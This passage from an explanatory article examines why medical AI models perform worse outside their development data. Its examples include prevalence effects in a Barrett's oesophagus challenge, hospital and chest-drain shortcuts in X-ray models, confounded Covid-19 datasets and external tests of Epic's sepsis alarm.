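Readers cannot tell from the study how much accuracy each system lost outside curated data. Only five of the 23 invited companies took part, and the published results do not show which company made which system, so there is no way to compare a system's score with the one its maker had reported earlier.

### Why a rare disease produces so many false alarms

Researchers often collect roughly equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, because a model needs enough examples of both. This balance need not affect sensitivity or specificity, but it greatly changes the positive predictive value. The table shows what happens when a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% is used to test 10,000 people.

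| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Diseased people flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 8.3% |

The model misclassifies 10% of healthy people and 10% of diseased people. When only 1% of people have the disease, however, 11 of every 12 alarms are false because healthy people far outnumber diseased people.

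The RARE25 challenge tested this in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower gullet and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular camera examinations so that doctors can catch neoplasia (early cancerous or precancerous growth) while it is still easy to treat. Well under 1% of patients whose lining shows no precancerous change develop cancer in a given year, so doctors see far more normal images than abnormal ones.

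*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect neoplasia in images. The organisers released 3,095 training images from two Dutch hospitals, of which 158 showed neoplasia. Eleven teams from seven countries then submitted models for a final test on 23,176 hidden images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it. About 12% of the test images were therefore abnormal, far more than a clinic would see, so the organisers also drew 1,000 random samples that kept all the normal images but only enough abnormal ones to give a ratio of 100 normal to 1 abnormal. They ranked the teams by positive predictive value at the threshold where a model detected 90% of the neoplasia.

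The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 models. On the full test set, its AUROC was 0.920 and its positive predictive value was 32.0%. With 100 negative cases for every positive one, its positive predictive value was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each correct alarm, and no team reached 4%.

Nearly all of this drop comes from the lower share of abnormal images. A positive predictive value of 32.0% on the full set implies that the winning model flagged about 27% of the normal images. If it flags the same share when only one image in 101 is abnormal, its positive predictive value should be about 3.3%, close to the reported figure. The model distinguished abnormal from normal images as well as before. The team had also adjusted its predictions for the expected prevalence, but this doesn't change how the images rank, so it can't reduce false alarms at a fixed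 sensitivity.

Other results do show a loss of accuracy. A University of Tokyo team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 on held-out images across repeated splits of the training set, but 0.771 on a separate development set. The team attributed the drop to differences in hospitals and imaging conditions. A University of York team reported that its model gave correct answers 97.25% of the time on held-out training images. About 95% of the training images were normal, so a program that called every image normal would have scored almost as well.

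The spectrum effect also appeared in the example images that Jaspers and colleagues present. Every team detected the more advanced growths, but most models did poorly on the very subtle ones, which are the lesions doctors would most want help with.

The false-alarm figures do not directly give the number of false alarms a doctor would see in a working day. They count single images, whereas an examination produces many images of the same patient, and several alarms may concern the same harmless spot. All the images also came from one model of endoscopy system, so the challenge did not test performance on other equipment.

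### Patients whom nobody tested

If a disease needs a scan or a biopsy to confirm it, medical records reliably show who has it only among patients whom a doctor chose to test. This is the selective labels problem, and it can affect a dataset even when researchers have removed nothing from it.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease, 50 with typical symptoms and 50 with unusual ones. Doctors test 80% of the patients with typical symptoms and 20% of those with unusual symptoms. A model detects the disease in 90% of the typical cases and 50% of the unusual ones.

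| | Typical symptoms | Unusual symptoms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Diseased patients whom doctors test | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Tested patients whom the model flags | 36 | 5 | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| All diseased patients whom the model would flag | 45 | 25 | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Evaluating the model on the available diagnoses would give a sensitivity of 82%, but its true sensitivity is 70%. The doctors' choice of whom to test also affects training. The training data contain four times as many typical cases as unusual ones, although the two are equally common, so the model has fewer examples from which to learn the unusual ones. The problem is worse if the records treat untested patients as healthy. The 40 untested patients with unusual symptoms then become examples of people without the disease, and the model learns to miss the same kind of patient that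 the doctors missed.

Weighting can correct the evaluation in this example. Doctors tested one in five patients with unusual symptoms, so each tested patient can stand for five. They tested four in five patients with typical symptoms, so each of those stands for 1.25. The weighted number of detected cases is 36 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 70, which gives the correct sensitivity of 70%.

A new hospital may also see a different mix of patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to account for this covariate shift and for selective labels at the same time. They estimate the model's expected error at the new hospital as the average, over patients at the original one, of

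[p_new(X) / p_old(X)] × [D / π(X)] × L

Here L measures the model's error for a patient with features X, D is 1 if doctors tested the patient and 0 if they did not, and π(X) is the probability that they would test a patient with those features. The first factor is an importance weight, which adjusts for the new hospital's mix of patients, and the second is the weight from the example above. The calculation needs patient features from the new hospital but no diagnoses, so the hospital could use it before switching a model on. Ulichney and Coston use a more elaborate version that corrects some of the error from estimating these quantities. In experiments with intensive-care records, its estimate came closer to the true error than those of methods that dealt with only one of the two problems.

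Weighting works only if every kind of patient had some chance of being tested, because no weight can make up for a group that doctors never tested. The new hospital's patients must also overlap with those at the old one, and patients with the same features must have the same risk at both.

The remaining assumption is that the recorded features capture everything relevant to the doctors' choice. Doctors often act on things that aren't recorded, such as how pale a patient looks. If they test the pale patients, those patients are probably sicker than untested ones with identical records. A model trained on them will overestimate the risk for untested patients, and weighting will not correct this. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that they cannot use the available data to directly test this assumption or the assumption of equal risk at both hospitals. A hospital could check whether the records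 capture enough by testing a random sample of patients its doctors would otherwise send home, but those patients would undergo a scan or biopsy that no doctor thought they needed.

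## How can a model score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease?

Developers often pool images from several hospitals to gather enough cases or add variety. If the disease is much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, any trace of where an image came from also helps predict the disease. Such traces include the make of scanner, the markers that technicians place beside the patient and the way the hospital stores its files. A model that relies on them scores well on held-out images from the same hospitals but worse on images from a new one. Researchers have measured this fault in medical models.

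### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

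Part of this gap exists because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images showed outpatients. Labelling probably contributed too. The Mount Sinai labels were extracted by software from radiologists' reports, and a case counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The other two collections used stricter labels.

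Zech and colleagues trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table shows each model's AUROC on images not used to train it.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

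The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images, an apparently large improvement, but at each hospital alone it did about as well as the model trained only there. In Indiana it scored 0.815. When the threshold was set for each test to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

The joint model's score of 0.815 in Indiana was the highest of the three, so pooling did not make it worse there. But only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true score could plausibly be from 0.745 to 0.885, and the ranking of the three models may be due to chance. It is much more certain that the joint model's score of 0.931 overstated how well it would do at a new hospital.

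### How far the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

Zech and colleagues tested a trivial rule that ignores the image and ranks patients only by how common pneumonia is at their hospital. The rule had an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set because of the number of patients at each hospital.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |
| Share from the hospital that the rule favours | 91.5% from Mount Sinai | 79.9% from NIH |

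Under the rule, every Mount Sinai patient ranks above every NIH patient, and patients at the same hospital tie. AUROC compares patients with pneumonia to patients without it, which gives four kinds of pair:

- The patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. This happens in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs, and the rule is right.
- Both are from Mount Sinai, in 0.915 × 0.201 = 18.4% of pairs. The rule gives a tie, which counts as half.
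- Both are from NIH, in 0.085 × 0.799 = 6.8% of pairs. This is also a tie.
- The patient with pneumonia is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai, in 0.085 × 0.201 = 1.7% of pairs. The rule is wrong.

The AUROC is therefore 0.731 + (0.184 + 0.068) / 2 = 0.857. This is the mean of 91.5% and 79.9%, because the AUROC of any rule with only two scores is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The result differs slightly from 0.861 because the test set is a sample of the patients, with slightly different proportions.

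The same four groups show how the joint model reached 0.931. It correctly ranked 80.5% of the pairs within Mount Sinai and 73.3% of the pairs within NIH, and these two groups make up about a quarter of all pairs. To reach 0.931, it must have correctly ranked at least 98% of the pairs that compared a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. Some of that success may be real, since Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. But the model trained only on Mount Sinai data, which could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia, scored 0.862 on the same pooled test.

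### An experiment that isolates the cause

A model can use the hospital as a clue only if it can tell hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of both the NIH images (22,050 of 22,062) and the Mount Sinai images (8,386 of 8,388), and 95.6% of the Indiana images.

This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia model used it. The hospitals also differed in their patients and labels, which might explain the drop in performance in Indiana. So the researchers drew five new sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a model on each set, then tested it on held-out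 patients from that set and on the Indiana images. The third column below is calculated the same way as the 0.857 above.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC of hospital alone | Model's internal AUROC | Model's AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
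| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. The internal score rose as the hospitals' pneumonia rates diverged, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The image sources and labelling methods stayed the same throughout, so the score most likely rose because the hospital had become a better predictor of pneumonia.

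The Indiana scores were lower for all four unbalanced sets than for the balanced one. This suggests that a model learns less about pneumonia when it can use the hospital to predict the diagnosis. But with 39 positive cases, the plausible ranges overlap widely (0.552 to 0.730 for the most unbalanced set and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one), so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for inflated internal scores.

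A calibrated model should take the hospital into account, because a patient is more likely to have pneumonia at a hospital where a third of X-rays show it than at one where 1% do. But this adjustment raises or lowers the predicted risk for everyone at a hospital together, so it can't help a doctor there decide which patients are ill. At a hospital the model has never seen, the adjustment depends on which training hospital's images the new ones happen to resemble.

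Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, a network correctly distinguished inpatient wards from the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

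### Treatment as a sign of disease

Some shortcuts exist at every hospital because they come from ordinary medical care. A pneumothorax, for example, is a lung collapsed by air that has escaped into the space around it. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain is easy to see on an X-ray and usually means somebody has already found the pneumothorax.

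*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on the NIH's public X-ray collection. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did.

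| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | – |

The model did worst on untreated patients, who needed it most because a pneumothorax can be fatal without treatment but is usually harmless once treated. This didn't show in the overall score because most of the cases were already treated. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the three AUROCs can't all use the same comparison group. If they did, the overall figure would be about 0.91. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found that performance fell when researchers excluded images with drains, both in the NIH collection and in CheXpert, another public collection.

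External validation might not reveal that a model is recognising the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung rather than the collapse itself. Other hospitals also insert drains, so the model could still score well on their stored images. Zech and colleagues point out that it might fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive with a collapsed lung and no drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for any unlabelled subgroup on which a model does unusually well or badly. Shortcuts are only one cause. A separate model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones because of the spectrum effect, which doesn't require a misleading feature. The chest drain is more worrying because a model can score highly by detecting it while having learned little about the disease.

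Ink on the skin can mislead a model in a similar way. Surgeons and dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole before removing it, so marked moles may be more likely to be cancerous. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier model for distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles. The model rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them was marked, and its specificity fell significantly. The paper kept marked images in its own dataset. Its researchers thought the risk was smaller there because all the lesions needed removal, but they accepted that doctors might be more likely to outline the thicker melanomas.

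### Hip fractures and the way hospitals work

An X-ray can also contain clues to what a doctor suspected before ordering it. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They trained models to predict 20 things from the image: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient, such as age and whether they had recently fallen, and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures.

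All 20 models did better than chance. The AUROC was 0.78 for predicting fractures, 1.00 for identifying the scanner, and 0.79 for predicting whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Most of the other facts the models predicted were associated with fractures. A model that used only data on the hospital's procedures predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

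To find out what the image model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 test images with fractures and changed the comparison images without fractures. They chose each new comparison set from patients who were more similar to those with fractures.

| How the comparison patients were similar | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient facts | 0.67 |
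| Patient facts and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

With the closest matching, the model did no better than chance. In their 2018 preprint, Badgeley and colleagues also reported that, at thresholds catching 74% of fractures, the model correctly cleared 74% of patients without a fracture in the ordinary test set but only 37% in the fully matched one.

Matching makes the task harder. If a doctor marked an order as a priority, the patient probably had symptoms that suggested a fracture, and their X-ray may look more like a fracture even if the bone is intact. The spectrum effect could explain some of the drop. But the model lost almost all of its ability to detect fractures, which should not have happened if it recognised broken bones.

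The model's design may have contributed to the problem. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and averaged each feature over the image. That process could easily erase a thin fracture line but would preserve the overall look of a scanner's images.

They repeated the test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but the result suggests that a model can learn to detect fractures without depending on such clues.

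Even an accurate model can mislead doctors if it relies on facts they already have. A doctor who knows that a patient is old and has fallen will already suspect a fracture. If the model's warning reflects those same facts, the doctor may mistake it for new evidence and count the facts twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together and could allow for the overlap. The loss was small, but AUROC measures only how well patients are ranked by risk, not whether double counting exaggerated the risks.

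### Covid-19 models trained on separate sources

The largest group of suspect models came from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Few hospitals had many images of the new disease, so researchers gathered Covid-19 X-rays from journal articles and public websites, and took X-rays of other patients from older collections. All the patients with Covid-19 came from one source and all those without it from another. In the pneumonia example, this would correspond to a prevalence of 100% at Mount Sinai and 0% at NIH. A rule based only on the source would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

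*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes this as near worst-case confounding. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets without learning any true signs of disease.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers on Covid-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. Sixteen of them took their comparison patients from a pneumonia collection made up entirely of children aged one to five, often without mentioning their ages. Since the Covid-19 patients were adults, a model could score well by telling adults from small children.

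Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the X-rays. Without them, a model could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUROCs between 0.92 and nearly 1. It could also predict which images showed Covid-19 patients, with an AUROC of 0.68.

Many public collections were also what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", which combine older collections. The people who assembled one did not realise that one of its parts already contained another. Such duplicates can put the same image in both the training and test sets. In one reviewed paper, the supposedly external test collection included both training datasets.

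### How researchers traced the Covid-19 shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues built models the same way as the published ones and tested what the models had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 Covid-19 X-rays, mostly from scientific articles, with 112,120 pre-pandemic X-rays from the NIH. For a fairer comparison, they made a second dataset entirely from Spain's Valencia region. It had 1,596 Covid-19 X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 other X-rays from a single hospital, taken over a different period.

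A model trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. This presumably means half of its advantage over chance, since halving a high AUROC would leave it at about 0.5. Models trained on the Spanish dataset also did well internally and poorly on the other dataset. Taking all the images from one region did not prevent the problem.

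DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning irrelevant details, had just as large a gap. The label also meant different things in different datasets. Images in journal articles tend to show visible signs of Covid-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

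To find the shortcuts, the researchers started with heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the edges of the image or the letters technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. They then trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays of patients without Covid-19 to resemble those of patients with it, and the reverse. This network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the borders of the image.

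Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images by hand. They swapped the side markers between one X-ray with Covid-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of Covid-19 by about a million for the patient without the disease, and divided them by about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size generally had far less effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in Covid-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These are single examples, but they show that the model responded to the features the heatmaps had highlighted.

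Even the Spanish score probably overstated how well the models recognised Covid-19, because some shortcuts work in both datasets. The position of the shoulders differed between Covid-19 images and others in much the same way in each. In images from new hospitals, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. Roberts and colleagues explain that the beam's direction can indicate how sick a patient is, because technicians X-ray immobile patients from the front for convenience. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of Covid-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They measured the half of that performance that disappeared in Spain, but not how much of the remainder came from shortcuts.

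### How many Covid-19 models were fit for use?

Roberts and colleagues found that none of the models in the 61 papers they reviewed was ready for clinical use. Their search for papers published or posted between 1 January and 3 October 2020 returned 2,212, of which 415 looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. They kept 319 after reading the full texts, then excluded 258 of those because the documentation was too poor to reproduce the work reliably.

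Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one aspect of the study design, and the risk was unclear in the other seven. Only 12 papers tested their model on truly external data. Reported accuracies for the X-ray models ranged from 88% to 99%.

The review did not test the models, so it can't show how many relied on shortcuts. Some may have been better than their papers suggested, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their documentation rules excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals. They conclude that the reported scores were not good enough evidence for using any of the models on patients. This conclusion applies only to work that appeared by 3 October 2020.

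A later model gives some idea of a less distorted score. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a Covid-19 model on X-rays from 9,860 patients at one institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out patients from the same set and 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution. The models and patients differ too much for a direct comparison with the earlier papers, but one would expect lower scores when the X-rays of sick and healthy patients don't come from separate sources.

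The faulty models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was likely to be "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed Covid-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### What heatmaps revealed and missed

Heatmaps worked best when the shortcut was a distinct object away from the diseased organ. In Zech and colleagues' study, heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians had placed in the corner of the image to mark the patient's side. The tokens are not signs of pneumonia, so highlighting them is good evidence of a shortcut.

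But removing the tokens would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 squares and tested how well their hospital-recognition network could identify NIH images from each square. On average, 36 of the 49 squares were each enough for the network to be at least 95% certain that the image came from NIH. The clues were spread across most of the image, perhaps because of differences in scanning or file compression. A heatmap that highlights the lungs might therefore reflect either pneumonia or the way the hospital processed that part of the image.

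Heatmaps show which part of an image a model relies on, but not which feature in that part it uses. A chest drain lies close to the collapsed lung it treats, so a heatmap centred on the drain could look reasonable. A radiologist had to read through the model's errors to find that shortcut.

A heatmap can also look sensible when the dataset is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs in each X-ray before classifying it. Their heatmaps agreed with the areas that radiologists had identified as important, but their experiments still showed signs of dataset bias.

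### Shortcuts that hospital records do not mention

The main experiments on these shortcuts date from 2018 to 2020, but researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists site-specific artefacts and traces of hospital procedures among the causes of hidden failures in medical imaging. It adds that failures important to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have about each image.

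Developers usually look for such failures by comparing a model's accuracy between recorded groups, such as men and women. This can't reveal a problem with chest drains if nobody recorded which patients had one. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about properties of the image signal that hospitals don't record. Software that detects unusual images may not help, because a small change in how a scanner produces images can reduce accuracy without making them look unusual.

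Software can also group the images by the features the network has computed from them, so that researchers can look for groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with the most errors and 84% of those in the group with the fewest, so a radiologist comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of spotting the shortcut. The method worked less well on X-rays of bones and joints. Metal implants appeared in 29% of the images in one group and 26% in the other, even though the model recognised abnormal images with implants much better than abnormal images in general.

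*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* gives a reason to expect such misses: training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task, so the features may no longer contain the variation the search is meant to find. This can't be true of every shortcut, because in Zech and colleagues' network, differences between hospitals accounted for more of the variation in the features than pneumonia did. Grouping may therefore find the strongest shortcuts and miss subtler ones.

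## What happened when sepsis alarms were tested in other hospitals?

A sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted ranked patients by risk much less accurately in outside tests than its developer had reported. Differences between patients explain some of the gap. The researchers who ran the tests also defined sepsis and its onset differently from the developer, and such choices can change a model's score more than moving it to another hospital does. A newer version of the alarm ranks patients better, but most of its warnings are still false.

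### How the alarm works

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute notes that common signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat can resemble those of other conditions.

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk. It is a logistic regression, which gives each fact in the patient's record a weight and adds them up:

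log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact such as the patient's age, temperature or latest blood result, each b is a weight learned in training, and p is the estimated risk. The software repeats the calculation every 15 or 20 minutes and gives a score from 0 to 100. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that each hospital chooses. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

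The alarm's inputs include antibiotic orders. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and the order can then raise the patient's score. The alarm may therefore go off because a doctor has already recognised the disease, much as a model that detects collapsed lungs may respond to the chest drain used to treat them.

### The first large outside test

Epic built its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported. Epic's own tests gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

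Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had supplied none of the training data. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. The table shows the results at a threshold of 6.

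| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm went off in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alarm for each patient. Without its help, doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, so the alarm could have sped up treatment for at most 7% of patients with sepsis.

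Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model to their hospital (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The first objection is weak because a threshold of 6 is within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases without changing the AUROC. Tuning might have helped, but the test can't show by how much.

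### Was the cause distributional shift?

The two tests differed in more than the hospital, though an editorial on the study took the obvious view that a model that works in one setting may not work in another, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the other differences in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that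 mattered to patients.

Another hospital system, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. This suggests that the definition of sepsis mattered, but the patients were also different. A better test keeps the patients the same and changes only how sepsis cases are counted.

Kamran and colleagues examined the effect of timing using 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. They gave each stay the highest score it reached during a chosen period, then varied the period. In the strictest version, the period ended at the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis.

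| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same in all three rows, so distributional shift cannot explain the differences between them. With the most generous counting, the model did better at Michigan than Epic had reported. That score is useless to doctors because it includes warnings about patients who already had sepsis. Still, timing alone can produce a gap larger than the one between Epic's figures and the 0.63 from 2021. Shift may also have contributed to that 2021 gap, but researchers would need Epic's original results under the stricter rule to measure its share.

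The last row suggests that the alarm could not identify sepsis before doctors suspected it. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

Some of the fall to 0.47 may have occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay, rather than because the model copies doctors. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so reliance on doctors' actions may account for only the remaining 0.06.

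An AUROC below 0.5 also means that patients with sepsis tended to score lower than the others. This may be a side effect of using each patient's highest score, because patients whose scores count for several days have more chances to reach a high one. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours.

The definition of sepsis also matters, though apparently less than timing. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. They ran it silently on 198,494 encounters, including emergency visits as well as admissions, and compared the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

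| Definition of sepsis | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, from Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3, common in clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, from the CDC's surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to 0.09. The gap between Epic's figures for the first version and the Michigan result was 0.13 to 0.20, so a similar effect would explain only part of it.

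### The same alarm in nine hospitals

Real differences between hospitals are easier to see when one study tests the same model at several of them. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the study. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the results for each hospital from the researchers and report them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

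| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The alarm was worst at ranking patients by risk at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. A higher rate of disease would not lower AUROC by itself, so the patients probably differed in other ways. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several conditions. Such patients can have abnormal vital signs and blood results without sepsis, which makes them harder to distinguish from patients who have it. This would be a spectrum effect, and the pattern across hospitals is the best evidence in this case that a change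 in patients reduced accuracy.

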